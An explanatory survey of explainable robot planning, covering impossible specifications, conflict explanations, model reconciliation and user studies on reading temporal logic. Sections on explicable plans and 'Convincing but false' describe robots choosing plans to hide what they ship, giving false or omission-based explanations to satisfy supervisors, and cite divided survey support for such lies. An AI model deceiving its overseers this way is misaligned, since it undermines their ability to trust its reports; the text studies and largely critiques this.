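Some robots can achieve their instructions only under certain conditions in their environment. Raman and Kress-Gazit (2013), in *Explaining Impossible High-Level Robot Behaviors*, study robots that must keep reacting to their sensors. They call instructions unsatisfiable if the robot will fail whatever happens, and unrealizable if the environment could make it fail. For example, instructions to patrol two rooms are unsatisfiable if there is no route between the rooms, but only unrealizable if there is a route and someone might shut a door on it.

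The robot can also fail in two ways. In a deadlock, it reaches a state where every move breaks a rule. In a livelock, it can keep moving forever but never reaches one of its goals.

One of their examples is a robot that plays hide-and-seek. It must start hiding when it senses that it has found the other player, keep counting until it hears a whistle, and never hide and count at the same time. Each instruction sounds sensible, but the robot deadlocks if its sensor reports that it has found the player while it is still counting, because it then has to hide and count at once. The program highlights the sentences involved. The missing assumption, which seems too obvious to state, is that the robot won't find anyone before it starts looking. The whole game needs a few more such assumptions.

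A livelock is harder to demonstrate because no single moment shows the failure. Raman and Kress-Gazit turn it into a game in which the user moves the robot and the program controls the environment. In one example, the robot starts on the deck of a house and must reach the porch through either the kitchen or the bedroom and then the living room. It may not enter the kitchen when it senses a person or the living room when it senses fire. The program first makes the robot sense a person, so the user moves it to the bedroom. The program then replaces the person with a fire, which blocks the living room. When the user moves the robot back to the deck, the person reappears. After a few rounds, the user can see that this could go on forever.

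The highlighting in the 2013 program was often too broad. *Unsynthesizable Cores* (Raman and Kress-Gazit, 2014) gives an example in which a robot has to reach a goal at the end of a corridor, stay out of region r5 when it senses a person, and keep its camera on. The robot can't reach the goal if it always senses a person. The older method would also highlight the camera rule, which is irrelevant to the problem. The newer one looks for a minimal set of requirements that is still impossible to satisfy, so it leaves the camera rule out. Such a set is a conflict in the sense defined earlier, except that the robot must be able to succeed in every environment that fits the stated assumptions.

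*Reachability-based Temporal Logic Verification for Reliable LLM-guided Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Choi, Pant and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that looks for the impossible part of a mission written in signal temporal logic (STL), which adds time bounds and numerical conditions to temporal logic. The program splits the mission into simpler formulas. For each one, it calculates all the starting states from which the vehicle could satisfy the formula, given its dynamics and the obstacles on the map. If the vehicle's actual starting state is not among them, that part of the mission is impossible. In one test, the researchers changed a mission so that the vehicle had to be in areas g2 and r1 at the same time. The program identified that requirement as the only impossible one, and a language model generated a message explaining that the areas were too far apart and suggesting that the user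 have the vehicle visit them separately.

This method reliably finds only conflicts that consist of a single requirement. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that two requirements can each pass the check even if the vehicle can't satisfy both, so cooking and the match would both pass. The program can also reject missions that are possible, because some of its simpler formulas are stricter than the originals. For example, it replaces "stay in the shop until you have bought the item" with "stay in the shop for the whole period, and buy the item at some point". A robot that must also bring the item home within that period can obey the first instruction but not the second.

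### Too many conflicts to read

The main task in the 131-person study had 19 goals, 224 conflicts and 313 corrections, which is more than anyone planning an afternoon will read. Even planning researchers who already knew the method found answers from Eifler and Hoffmann's tool hard to follow when an answer listed several conflicts.

People don't need the whole list, however, because a specific question rules out most of it. When each question named five goals, Eifler and colleagues found that the average answer contained fewer than seven conflicts in all but three of the domains they tested. *Counting and Reasoning with Plans* (2025) describes a tool that also lets users narrow down the options, by committing to one action at a time and seeing which plans remain.

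Some long lists of conflicts can be summarized briefly. In one game of Freecell, the player could finish any two suits within the budget but not three, which produces four conflicts of three suits each. Eifler and colleagues note that "you can finish only two suits" would be a better explanation, but their program doesn't look for such patterns. The longest list in their tests had 3,060 conflicts and came from a problem in which a robot carries balls between rooms. There are 3,060 ways to choose four balls from 18, so the whole list may mean only that the robot has time for three.

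Showing only some of the sets in an answer is riskier. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* treats any one set as sufficient. That is true of a "how" answer, but a user who wants goal B and is told only that it conflicts with goal A may give up A and find that B is still impossible because of goal C.

### Why the goals clash

Telling people which goals conflict doesn't tell them why. The parent learns that cooking and the match don't fit together, but not that both take up the evening. A parent who knew the reason might cook at lunchtime and keep both goals.

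Eifler and colleagues leave this problem open but suggest two approaches. A program could add intermediate properties that trace the causes from one goal to the other, or it could look for the smallest relaxation of the task that removes the conflict. The second approach would suit the truck with three packages, which could deliver all of them with 16 units of fuel instead of 13. Telling the user that the truck is three units short is much more useful than listing packages to abandon. Pacheck, Konidaris and Kress-Gazit do something similar for robots in *Automatic Encoding and Repair of Reactive High-Level Tasks*. When a task is impossible, their program suggests extra skills that would let the robot complete it.

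Another approach is to show where every attempt fails. *Why Couldn't You do that?* (2019) uses landmarks, which are conditions that every valid plan must meet at some point. An impossible task has no valid plans and therefore no useful landmarks, so the method takes them from a simplified, solvable version of the task. If you ignore prices, for example, every honest plan for leaving the shop with both items includes paying for the glasses and the watch. With the real prices, the robot can pay for either but not both, and the owner can see that money is the problem. The waypoints that Sarwar's software looks for play a similar role in physical movement. One example in *Exploring Inevitable Waypoints for Unsolvability Explanation in Hybrid Planning Problems* (2025) is a doorway on every route to the goal.

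### Rules that nobody should trade

The most serious objection is that this approach treats every goal as negotiable. Suppose the shop robot can afford only one item and has three goals: to leave with the glasses, to leave with the watch and never to steal. These goals form a single conflict, so the owner has three possible corrections: giving up the glasses, the watch or the rule against theft. The definitions do not distinguish the third correction from the other two.

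The usual remedy is to make such rules mandatory. Eifler and Hoffmann's tool has "global hard goals", which the program includes in every plan, and the 2026 system lets users lock a goal with the same effect. If the rule against theft is a hard goal, the conflict shrinks to {glasses, watch} and the owner has to choose between the two items. But the explanation no longer includes the rule, which is the reason the robot can't have both. A designer who wants to know what the robot could do without the rule has to unlock it and run the analysis again.

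Locking also creates only two classes of goal. If two locked rules clash, the program can report the conflict but can't determine which should take precedence, whereas a planner with ranked priorities can. Because a locked goal counts as an enforced goal, the published definition also allows the corrections offered in reply to "How can I make the task solvable?" to include dropping it. If the owner insisted on both items, the system could suggest giving up the rule against theft.

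## The view that an explanation should correct the listener's picture of the task

The first three views mostly assume that the agent and the person asking agree about the situation. Suppose the shop robot had no money because a transfer to its account failed, but its owner thinks it had plenty. The robot replies, as before, that the rule against stealing outranks the goal. The owner already knew about the rule and its priority, and is now more puzzled because they believe the robot could have paid. The robot's reasons are correct, but they leave out the failed transfer, which is what the owner needs to know about.

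The fourth view, known as model reconciliation, is that a good explanation supplies that missing fact. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2017) introduced the idea, and Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2021) give the fullest account of it in *Foundations of Explanations as Model Reconciliation*. They use the word "soliloquy" for an explanation given purely in terms of the agent's own model, which may suit a developer who knows that model well, but not most other people.

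Their example is Fetch, a real mobile robot that has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives, or it may topple over. To move a block, it picks the block up, tucks its arm, drives and puts the block down. Someone who doesn't know about the danger would think tucking the arm is unnecessary. Fetch could list its goal and the effects of every action, but that person only needs to hear that it can't drive until its arm is tucked.

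### The smallest change that makes the plan look right

A model here consists of the facts at the start, the goals, and the cost, preconditions and effects of each action. Write C(π, M) for the cost of plan π in model M, which is infinite if the plan doesn't work there, and C\*(M) for the cost of the cheapest plan in M. Let M_R be the robot's model and M_H the listener's. An explanation is a set of changes that turns M_H into a new model M′, subject to three conditions:

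- C(π, M_R) = C\*(M_R), so the plan is optimal in the robot's model.
- C(π, M′) = C\*(M′), so the plan is also optimal in the listener's updated model.
- Every change makes the listener's model agree with the robot's on one more point.

The second condition covers every foil the listener could think of, so nobody has to name one. In practice, M_H is only the robot's estimate of what the listener believes, written in the same format as its own model.

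Several sets of changes usually meet these conditions. The simplest is the full list of differences between the models, which may be very long. A *minimally complete* explanation is the smallest set that meets the conditions. A *minimally monotonic* explanation is the smallest set that still meets them no matter which of the remaining differences the listener later learns about.

Suppose a robot has to cross a damaged building. The main corridor would cost 6, the back stairs 8 and the path round the courtyard 10. The robot goes round the courtyard. Its supervisor has an old floor plan, and their models differ in three facts:

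| | Robot's model | Supervisor's model |
|---|---|---|
| Main corridor | blocked | open |
| Door to the back stairs | unlocked | locked |
| Back stairs | collapsed | intact |

The supervisor expects the robot to take the corridor. The next table shows what happens when the robot reports some of the facts in its model.

| The robot reports | Best route in the supervisor's updated model | Plan explained? |
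|---|---|---|
| nothing | corridor, 6 | no |
| the door, the stairs or both | corridor, 6 | no |
| the corridor | courtyard, 10 | yes |
| the corridor and the door | stairs, 8 | no |
| the corridor and the stairs | courtyard, 10 | yes |
| all three | courtyard, 10 | yes |

"The corridor is blocked" is therefore the minimally complete explanation, but it works only because the supervisor wrongly thinks the door to the stairs is locked. If a caretaker later mentions that the door is unlocked, the supervisor will conclude that the robot should have taken the stairs. The minimally monotonic explanation is that the corridor is blocked and the stairs have collapsed, which still justifies the robot's plan if the supervisor learns that the door is unlocked.

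Sreedharan and colleagues compare this with medicine. Doctors tell patients less than they tell colleagues, but what they tell patients has to remain valid as the patients learn more.

A monotonic explanation guarantees that the listener will accept the current plan, but it can leave out something they need to know to make the next one. For Fetch, the explanation is that the robot must lower its torso before driving, and that tucking the arm also lowers the torso. These two facts make the plan optimal whatever else the listener learns, but they don't include the fact that the arm itself must be tucked. A listener who then drives the robot might use its separate "crouch" action, which lowers the torso but leaves the arm out, and tip the robot over.

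### Searching over models

To find a minimally complete explanation, a program starts with the listener's current model and tries each single correction, then each pair, and so on. Each time, it runs a planner to check whether the robot's plan is optimal in the corrected model. The first set of corrections that passes is the smallest explanation.

The search for a monotonic explanation starts from the robot's model and works out how much the robot can leave unsaid. If leaving out a set of facts makes the plan look bad, the robot can't safely leave out any larger set that contains those facts, so the program can skip all such sets. On four problems with ten differences each, Sreedharan and colleagues found that this cut the number of models to examine from 1,024 to between 32 and 128.

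The number of possible models doubles with each extra difference, and checking each model requires solving a planning problem. In tests on a block-stacking domain, finding a minimally complete explanation took between 2 and 19 seconds with three differences, and between 48 seconds and nearly two hours with ten. The share of facts the listener needed also varied. Planetary rover problems required one or two facts out of ten, while delivery problems required four or five out of five.

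A faster version replaces the check for optimality with simpler tests, such as whether the plan works and whether the listener's expected plan fails. On two of the delivery problems it returned three facts, but the smallest complete explanation had five, so the listener could still have found a plan that looked better.

Sarwar questions whether explanations need optimal plans at all, since for hybrid systems a program can't always carry out the check in the definition.

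### Wrong about the map, the rules or their order

The same approach can correct beliefs about specifications. Sreedharan and colleagues' models include goals but not ranked rules, though a designer could add each rule and its priority as further facts. Here are three owners of the shop robot that came home with nothing because it had no money:

| What the owner believes | What the owner expected | What the robot should say |
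|---|---|---|
| The robot had enough money. | pick up, buy, leave | It couldn't afford the item. |
| The robot has no rule against theft. | pick up, leave | It has one, which outranks the goal. |
| The goal outranks the rule. | pick up, leave | The rule outranks the goal. |

The robot did the same thing for the same reasons each time, but each owner needs a different answer.

The first owner was wrong about the world, and the other two were wrong about the robot's instructions. If the third owner still objects after learning the ranking, the dispute is about the ranking itself, and model reconciliation can't settle that dispute.

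### Guessing what the listener believes

One objection is that the robot doesn't know what the listener believes. If it underestimates what the supervisor knows, it tells them things they already know, and if it overestimates, it leaves out a fact they need. The basic method also assumes that the listener can work out the best plan in any model, but a supervisor with a perfect map may still not see that the courtyard is the best route.

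Sreedharan and colleagues handle uncertainty about the listener's beliefs by having the robot consider a set of possible listeners. The robot can then look for a single explanation that works for all of them. To do this, the program builds one model in which every uncertain belief makes the task as easy as possible and another in which every one makes it as hard as possible. A plan that works in the hardest model works in all of them, and if no plan beats it in the easiest model, none beats it in any. With 16 possible listeners, this took 292 seconds, compared with 936 for treating them one by one. The same method can find one explanation for a group of actual listeners.

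Such an explanation may tell people things they already know, so the robot can ask questions first. If the robot in the damaged building isn't sure whether the supervisor thinks the door is locked, it can mention both the corridor and the stairs, or it can ask about the door and mention only the corridor if the supervisor thinks the door is locked. Asking saves no time here, because one question and one fact take as long as two facts, but one answer can sometimes make several facts unnecessary.

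The robot's estimate may also be wrong in ways it hasn't considered. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, in *Human-Aware Planning Revisited*, suggest that if an explanation fails to satisfy the listener, the robot should conclude that its estimate is wrong and gather more information. That works only if the listener says the explanation was unsatisfactory, and someone who is busy or embarrassed may just say "fine".

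Recent systems use language models to avoid building a complete model of the listener. Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026) work with a wheelchair-mounted robotic arm in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*. When a user asks why the arm can't grasp the "greenish cup", a language model compares the question with the robot's records. It checks whether the records include such objects, whether the action is possible, whether the robot has detected the cup, and whether a precondition is missing. The first mismatch becomes the explanation. The system only has to infer the belief behind the question, which is much easier than estimating everything the user thinks.

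In tests on 40 short interactions, the explanations were always correct when the robot had failed to detect an object, and correct 79 per cent of the time when a precondition was missing. Many of the errors came from odd names in the robot's records, such as "ikea_bagganas" for a kitchen cabinet, which the language model sometimes took for a bag. Adding a glossary raised the accuracy to 92 per cent. The system can explain why an action is unavailable, but not yet why one plan is better than another.

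*Mind the Prompt* (2026) describes a system that estimates how well users understand and how closely they are paying attention, then has a language model adapt its explanations of plans accordingly. This may help with wording and level of detail, but it doesn't identify which fact a particular listener has wrong.

### When the agent is the one to correct

The robot's own model can be wrong too. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a book on planning with people in mind, describes a planning assistant for fire commanders called RADAR. In one example, RADAR's plan includes alerting the fire chief before sending out large engines and again before sending out rescuers. When the commander asks why, RADAR replies that the chief must be alerted before either can be sent. The commander accepts this for the rescuers but rejects it for the engines. RADAR then changes its model and makes a new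 plan.

The wheelchair robot also accepts corrections. If it says that it can't open a drawer because the drawer is already open, the user can answer that the drawer is closed, and the robot overwrites its record. This helps if the robot's camera was wrong, but if the user was wrong, the robot's record now contains the user's mistake.

A better system would work out who is right. Moorman, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models*, propose one that assumes neither the person nor the robot has a complete model. When the person interrupts the robot or does something unexpected, a language model is used to identify who is missing information and what information is missing. They plan to test this with people and a robot preparing a dinner party. In that experiment, each side's beliefs will be true but incomplete,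 so the two can pool what they know without having to resolve contradictions, which is harder.

Sometimes the mistake is in the specification, because the person who wrote it was wrong about the agent. *Goal Alignment* (2023) points out that people choose goals based on their beliefs about a robot's abilities. Sikes and Sreedharan (2026), in *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, give the example of a customer who asks a bank's chatbot to pay the rent. The customer expects it to schedule a credit card payment for the end of the month, but it pays immediately from the customer's current account, which triggers overdraft fees. The chatbot could explain that its plan was the quickest way to achieve the stated goal, but the goal itself needs correcting.

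Choosing the objective more carefully won't always help. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) proves that in some cases, every reward function that gives the right behaviour in the person's model can give the wrong behaviour in the robot's. In those cases, either the person has to learn more about the robot, or the robot has to learn more about what the person expects.

Sikes and Sreedharan tested whether language models could recover such unstated goals from the two models and the plan the person expected. The best of the fairly small models they tested found 75 per cent of the hidden goals on the rover problems, and found all of them without adding any false ones in 56 per cent of cases. On the satellite problems, the figures were 55 and 15 per cent. No model asked a clarifying question unless the prompt told it to, although asking improved the results in some domains. *Robots That Know What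 to Ask* (2026) describes a more active approach, in which the robot names the part of its objective it is unsure about and then asks for demonstrations.

### Choosing a less surprising plan

A robot can avoid having to explain a surprising plan by choosing one the listener already expects, which researchers call an explicable plan. This isn't always possible. The robot in the damaged building can't take the corridor even if its supervisor expects it to. But suppose a fallen wall has opened a short cut, so the robot's best route costs 10, while the supervisor knows only of a route that costs 12 and is still open. The robot can take the short cut and explain it, or take the longer route without explaining.

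Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, treat this as a single optimisation problem. The robot chooses a plan π and an explanation E together, so that π achieves the goal in the robot's model and is optimal in the listener's updated model. Among these pairs, it minimises

|E| + α × (C(π, M_R) − C\*(M_R))

where |E| is the number of facts in the explanation and α says how many facts are worth one unit of extra cost. If one fact is enough to explain the short cut, taking it scores 1 and taking the longer route scores 2α. The robot therefore explains if α is above one half and otherwise goes the long way. A low α makes sense for a rover on Mars, where communication is expensive.

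If the robot takes the longer route, the supervisor sees nothing odd, doesn't ask and never learns about the short cut, so the robot incurs the extra 2 units on every trip. If the formula treats breaking a strict rule in the specification as just an added cost, a robot with a low α might also break the rule to avoid having to explain itself. Designers can prevent this by making the rules hard goals.

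Plans can also differ in how much they reveal. In an example from *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, a robot at a port has to load a red crate onto a ship and take in new cargo. Its supervisor knows the starting inventory, but the sensors show only that something went onto the ship or that something arrived. The supervisor can work out from the remaining stock which crate it was if the robot loads it first, but not if the new cargo arrives first. The two plans are equally efficient, so a cooperative robot should load the crate first. A robot meant to hide what it was shipping could use the same reasoning to choose the other order.

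### Convincing but false

A robot that can work out which true fact would satisfy a listener can also work out which false one would. In *(When) Can AI Bots Lie?*, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2019) give the example of a building search after an earthquake, in which a searcher takes a roundabout route because rubble blocks the direct one in several places. An honest explanation has to mention every blockage. Falsely saying that a certain door is blocked would explain the route just as well in one sentence.

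Formally, allowing false explanations only requires dropping the condition that every change to the listener's model must agree with the robot's model. The remaining conditions are about whether the plan is optimal, and a false explanation can meet them as well as a true one. The search becomes larger, because there are more possible false statements than true ones. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* notes that true explanations may therefore be easier to compute, though this would do little to stop a designer who wants a robot to lie.

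Defenders of such lies argue that lying can help the team, for example when there is little time to talk. *Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems* (2019) describes a hypothetical personal assistant that tells white lies to get its user to eat healthily. Chakraborti and Kambhampati asked 147 people about the earthquake scenario and others like it, and opinion was sharply divided. About 60 per cent approved of the lie about the door when the listener was a robot. Support fell when participants heard that their teammate would probably find out about the lie, except when that teammate was a robot.

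Doctors have faced this question for longer. Chakraborti and Kambhampati quote the nineteenth-century doctor Oliver Wendell Holmes, who thought that patients should get only as much truth as was good for them. Support for that position has since declined among doctors and patients. One objection is that people can't properly consent to a plan if someone has hidden the facts about it. Another is that the robot may be wrong. If its sensors are faulty, a lie meant to help could send a teammate into danger, and the teammate would probably forgive an honest mistake more easily.

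Even a robot that says only true things can mislead. In the damaged building, "the corridor is blocked" satisfies the supervisor only because she falsely believes that the door to the stairs is locked. The robot knows that her belief is false and relies on it to keep the explanation short. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* acknowledges that one could call this lying by omission. Monotonic explanations would not rely on false beliefs, but they would be longer and take more time to find. Either way, the supervisor can't tell from the answer which kind of explanation the robot has given, or whether it is true.

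## Can people tell what a formal specification allows?

The supervisor in the damaged building has to rely on the robot's report that the corridor is blocked, but anyone can look up what a temporal logic formula means. The first view of explanation assumes that readers can also work out what the formula allows, and several research groups have tested whether they can.

Reading a specification can mean any of three tasks. Suppose the shop robot's owner has written the badly worded goal from earlier, "F leftStore and F holding".

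- Judging one trajectory: does a robot that picks up the item, puts it back and leaves satisfy the formula? It does.
- Judging everything the formula allows: does every robot that satisfies it come home with the item? No, as the same trajectory shows, but the owner has to think of that trajectory first.
- Judging whether the formula matches one's intent: is this what the owner wanted? Presumably not, but only the owner can say.

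Programs can help with the first two tasks, but the third, validation, is up to the owner.

### One trajectory at a time

*Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) is the most detailed catalogue of LTL mistakes. The work began with a talk on robot planning, in which the speaker made an error while introducing LTL. Two members of the team noticed the error, but neither the speaker nor most of the audience seemed to. The team then tested students from three successive years of a logic course, along with 29 researchers, most of whom worked in formal methods, which use mathematics to specify and check systems. The formulas were short, and many of them described a panel with red, green and blue lights.

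Certain misunderstandings kept coming up:

- Many people thought "x until y" could be true if x went on forever and y never happened. Half of one class and nine of the 11 students in another made this mistake when they described formulas in English.
- Some thought that x had to stop being true when y became true.
- Some read formulas as if they contained an "always" that wasn't there, or left it out when they wrote their own.
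- Some thought that "eventually" referred to the first opportunity. Asked to write that the red light is on in exactly one state, they wrote F(red and X G not red). This means that at some point the light is on and then stays off, so it also allows any number of earlier flashes. Four of the researchers' answers contained a mistake of this kind.

Omitting the "always" operator, G, was the most common error in writing formulas, and it can leave a rule with no effect. Without G, the rule against shoplifting is not(leftStore and holding and not bought), which applies only to the first step. The robot is inside the shop at that point, so every trajectory satisfies the formula, including those in which the robot steals.

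Participants described 15 to 24 per cent of the formulas incorrectly, depending on the group, and 28 to 47 per cent of the formulas they wrote were wrong. The researchers had the lowest error rate on both tasks. Even a correct answer can reflect a misunderstanding. If someone correctly writes "(x until y) and eventually y", the unnecessary second half suggests that they don't know "until" already guarantees it.

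*Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, a 2024 follow-up by Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, can be used to compare tasks. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers. The first three groups worked mainly with a version of LTL for finite trajectories.

| Group | Judge one trajectory | Describe a formula | Write a formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students on a course about autonomous agents, 2023 | 2 | 16 | 21 |
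| Students on the same course, 2024 | 3 | 16 | 25 |
| Researchers, mostly from a symposium on temporal logic | 8 | 20 | 34 |
| Embedded systems students, before any lecture on LTL | 27 | 48 | 66 |
| Embedded systems students, after a lecture | 20 | 39 | 63 |

The questions varied between groups, so the figures are best compared within each row. In every group, people found it easiest to judge one trajectory and hardest to write a formula. Guessing explains some of the difference, because a guess has an even chance of being right on a yes-or-no question but is unlikely to produce a correct formula.

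This is encouraging for contrastive explanations, at least when the listener has some training. If the robot explains that the alternative would have put it outside with an unpaid item, its owner only has to judge one trajectory against one rule, whereas predicting the robot's behaviour from the rules alone requires considering every trajectory they allow.

### Everything the rules allow

Papers on temporal logic often claim that it is interpretable. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) searched for papers from 2012 to 2022 that mentioned temporal logic together with interpretability, explainability or transparency, and found 25 that claimed people could interpret formal specifications. None had tested whether anyone but their own authors could do so, although a keyword search can miss relevant papers. Three cited social science to support their methods, but none of those three built the findings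 into its algorithm.

Siu and colleagues then ran a test of their own with 62 people, 13 of whom they classed as familiar with formal methods. Each participant saw the starting position for a game of capture the flag on a grid and a set of rules for the blue team, based on signal temporal logic (STL). To win, blue had to reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding any red players, who never moved. The participant had to decide which of three statements was true:

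- Blue will win if it follows the rules, whichever permitted plan it chooses.
- Blue could follow the rules and still lose.
- No plan can satisfy the rules.

Participants judged 30 cases each and received a small payment for every correct answer. On average they were right 45 per cent of the time, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing would have scored 33 per cent. But the rules guaranteed a win in half of the cases, so someone who always answered that a win was guaranteed would have scored about 50 per cent.

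Unfamiliar symbols don't seem to have been the main problem. Participants saw some rules as raw formulas, some as indented text with English words in place of the symbols, and some as decision trees. They tended to prefer the text, but their accuracy did not differ significantly between the three formats. Accuracy also did not depend significantly on the rules' length or depth of nesting, though none had more than 49 symbols.

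Participants were usually right when the rules guaranteed a win and usually wrong when the rules allowed blue to lose, a pattern more worrying than the average score. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped looking once they found one winning plan. An owner could make the same mistake in the shop by seeing that the robot can pick up the item, buy it and leave, and concluding that it will. Siu and colleagues also found signs of a similar bias when they reanalysed the answers from Greenman and colleagues' 2022 study, in which people seemed to have more trouble recognising that a trajectory broke a formula than that it satisfied one.

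The participants who knew formal methods scored somewhat higher. They were also very confident, and about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. The other participants were slightly more confident when they were right. Thirteen people are too few to say much about experts in general, but if the pattern holds, an expert's confidence in a specification is a poor reason to approve it.

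### Working through examples

A natural remedy is to have people try out the rules before they answer. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL*, tested this on 55 people with a similar game, in which a blue robot had to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming within one space of a red player. Suppose the rules require the robot to reach the goal within 30 steps and to keep away from red players for the first 20. The obvious route may win easily, but the robot could also follow both rules and still lose, by passing right next to a red player at step 25 and reaching the goal at step 28.

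Participants judged whether each of ten sets of rules guaranteed a win. One group simply answered, and the other two had to construct trajectories first. To answer yes, they had to produce three permitted trajectories that won, and to answer no, one permitted trajectory that lost. In one of these two groups, a program rejected any trajectory that broke the rules.

| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
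|---|---|---|
| No trajectories required | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Trajectories without feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Trajectories with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

Overall accuracy was 65 per cent, with a standard deviation of 15 points, and did not differ significantly between groups. With only 13 to 15 people per group in the analysis, the study could have missed a moderate benefit. Constructing trajectories took nearly twice as long and had no clear effect.

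The trajectories that participants drew help to explain why. In the group without feedback, 34 per cent of the trajectories broke the rules. Yet when the rules allowed a loss, participants who answered incorrectly were more likely to have drawn permitted trajectories than those who answered correctly. The participants who answered incorrectly had found several permitted ways to win, but no number of wins could prove that every permitted trajectory wins, because a single permitted loss would disprove it. Some of the participants who correctly answered that blue could lose had supported their answer with a trajectory that the rules forbade.

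One participant described a better approach, which was to imagine that the robot was trying to get caught and see whether the rules would stop it. Hurley and colleagues suggest training people to look for such cases, or having a program find them. They also wonder whether lawyers and forensic accountants, who look for loopholes for a living, would do better than experts in logic.

The rise from 45 to 65 per cent should not be read as progress, because the first study offered three possible answers and the second offered only two. Random guessing would score 33 per cent in the first and 50 per cent in the second, so participants beat guessing by about 12 and 15 percentage points respectively. The studies also used different games and rules, and the second average leaves out eight people who appeared to have given up.

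### Choosing a formula without reading it

If people are better at judging single trajectories than whole formulas, a program can ask them about trajectories and work out the formula from their answers. Roy and Huang's program for learning specifications does this, but they tested it only with simulated users. *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages* (Prasad, Austen and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar tool, PICK, on real people.

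The user of PICK describes a requirement in English, and a language model suggests several formulas. PICK then looks for trajectories on which the formulas disagree, and the user accepts or rejects each trajectory. The table shows how three trajectories would test three candidate formulas for the requirement that the red light is on in exactly one state.

| Red light | User's answer | (not red) U (red and X G not red) | F(red and X G not red) | F red |
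|---|---|---|---|---|
| off, on, then off forever | accept | true | true | true |
| on, off, on, then off forever | reject | false | true | true |
| on forever | reject | false | false | true |

The first formula is correct and agrees with every answer. PICK normally eliminates a formula when it conflicts with two answers, so that one mistaken answer doesn't eliminate the correct formula. It has already eliminated "F red". The middle formula, which some of the researchers wrote by mistake, conflicts with one answer, and PICK will eliminate it as soon as the user rejects another trajectory with an extra flash. The user never has to read any of the formulas. If PICK eliminates them all, either every candidate was wrong or the user's answers were inconsistent, which is useful to know before relying on a formula.

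In the LTL test, 50 people recruited online worked on three requirements for the lights. They had some programming experience, but the study did not assume any knowledge of LTL. They ended up with the correct formula 56.0 per cent of the time. In the two earlier studies of misconceptions, people trained in LTL were correct 43.3 and 44.0 per cent of the time on the same requirements.

The comparison favours PICK because its users chose from three to nine candidate formulas that always included the right one, whereas people in the earlier studies had to write each formula themselves. The wrong candidates were formulas that people in those studies had written. A random choice would have been right about 20 per cent of the time. PICK's users did significantly better on only one requirement, the one about exactly one state, where "eventually" is easy to misuse. The novices did well at the easier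 task that the tool is designed to give them, but they still failed 44 per cent of the time.

Prasad and colleagues also ran fairer comparisons in two other formal languages. Some participants chose directly from a list of candidates, while others chose between the same candidates by judging examples. One language was for policies that determine who may view or edit a document. On three problems in that language, participants who read the policies chose correctly 40 to 46 per cent of the time, compared with 60 to 70 per cent for those who judged examples. The difference was statistically significant on two of the three problems, but on one of those two only for participants who could see the list as well as the examples.

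The other language was regular expressions, which describe patterns in text. In one problem, about calendar dates, none of the candidates was correct. Only 26 per cent of the people who read the list of candidates noticed this, but about two thirds of those who judged examples rejected every candidate. This suggests that examples can reduce the tendency to approve. The LTL test had no group that read the same candidates, so the size of the benefit for temporal logic is less certain.

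Judging examples takes time, and the people who found the right formula typically had to judge 8 to 16 trajectories for each requirement. *Automating Requirements Formalization* (Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called ARTEMIS that keeps this number low even with hundreds of candidate formulas. It looks for a trajectory that about half of the remaining formulas allow, so either answer eliminates about half of them. It also breaks requirements into parts, so each trajectory involves fewer variables. In tests on real engineering requirements, ARTEMIS never needed more than 11 trajectories, while an older system needed up to 93.

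In that comparison, a program instead of a person played the user. It answered according to a formula written by an expert, so it never made a mistake. A person who judged each trajectory correctly 95 per cent of the time would have only about a 57 per cent chance of getting 11 in a row right, and a single wrong answer can eliminate the correct formula. Being able to recover from a wrong answer, as PICK can, may therefore matter more than asking as few questions as possible.

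### Whether the formula is what someone meant

People in all of these experiments were given a goal. The capture-the-flag players had to check for a guaranteed win, and PICK's users had to match a sentence about lights. This made it possible to mark the answers, but it left out a large part of validation, because a real owner may not have decided what should happen in unusual cases and may not realise there is anything to decide.

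Ordinary sentences are often ambiguous. For example, "the blue light will turn on" doesn't specify whether the light can already be on. Some participants in the 2022 study assumed it couldn't and wrote a formula that required it to be off first. Greenman and colleagues counted this as a reasonable reading of the sentence rather than a misunderstanding of LTL. When Mendoza and colleagues asked three experts to list every reasonable formal reading of some engineering requirements, one requirement for a medical ventilator had 64.

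Examples can help people notice such choices. An owner who sees a trajectory in which the robot picks up the item, puts it back and leaves will probably realise that the goal was badly worded. But tools like PICK and ARTEMIS mainly look for cases where the candidate formulas give different results. If every candidate contains the same mistake, the tool may never show the trajectory that would reveal it.

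Another option is to give people an English description of the formula, but a literal translation isn't enough. In *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic*, Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2025) describe an online tutor that automatically translates F(n → G z) as "Eventually, globally, z holds is necessary for n holds", which they admit is confusing. Language models can produce more natural descriptions. In *Augmenting, Not Replacing*, a classroom study by Halili, Spoletini and Grubb (2025), students learned LTL and then interpreted formulas with and without such descriptions, and the researchers used the results to improve the prompt that generates them. *Structured Interactions with LLMs to Support LTL* (Kung, Punuru and colleagues, 2026) examines how students use a language model's explanations while translating formulas into English.

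This research is about understanding what a formula means. A description helps readers check a formula against their intent only if it mentions the case they haven't thought of. "The robot will hold the item at some point and leave at some point" accurately describes the bad goal, and many owners would approve it. A description could also be wrong, and the people who most need one are the least able to notice the error.

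### The case for readable specifications

People who think specifications are readable can reply that these tests were artificial. Participants in the STL studies had a single session with an unfamiliar game, and most had no background in formal methods. An engineer who works with the same system for years should do better. Siu and colleagues accept that their scores don't predict performance in real work. They also describe earlier studies of the specification language Z, in which years of experience best predicted accurate reading.

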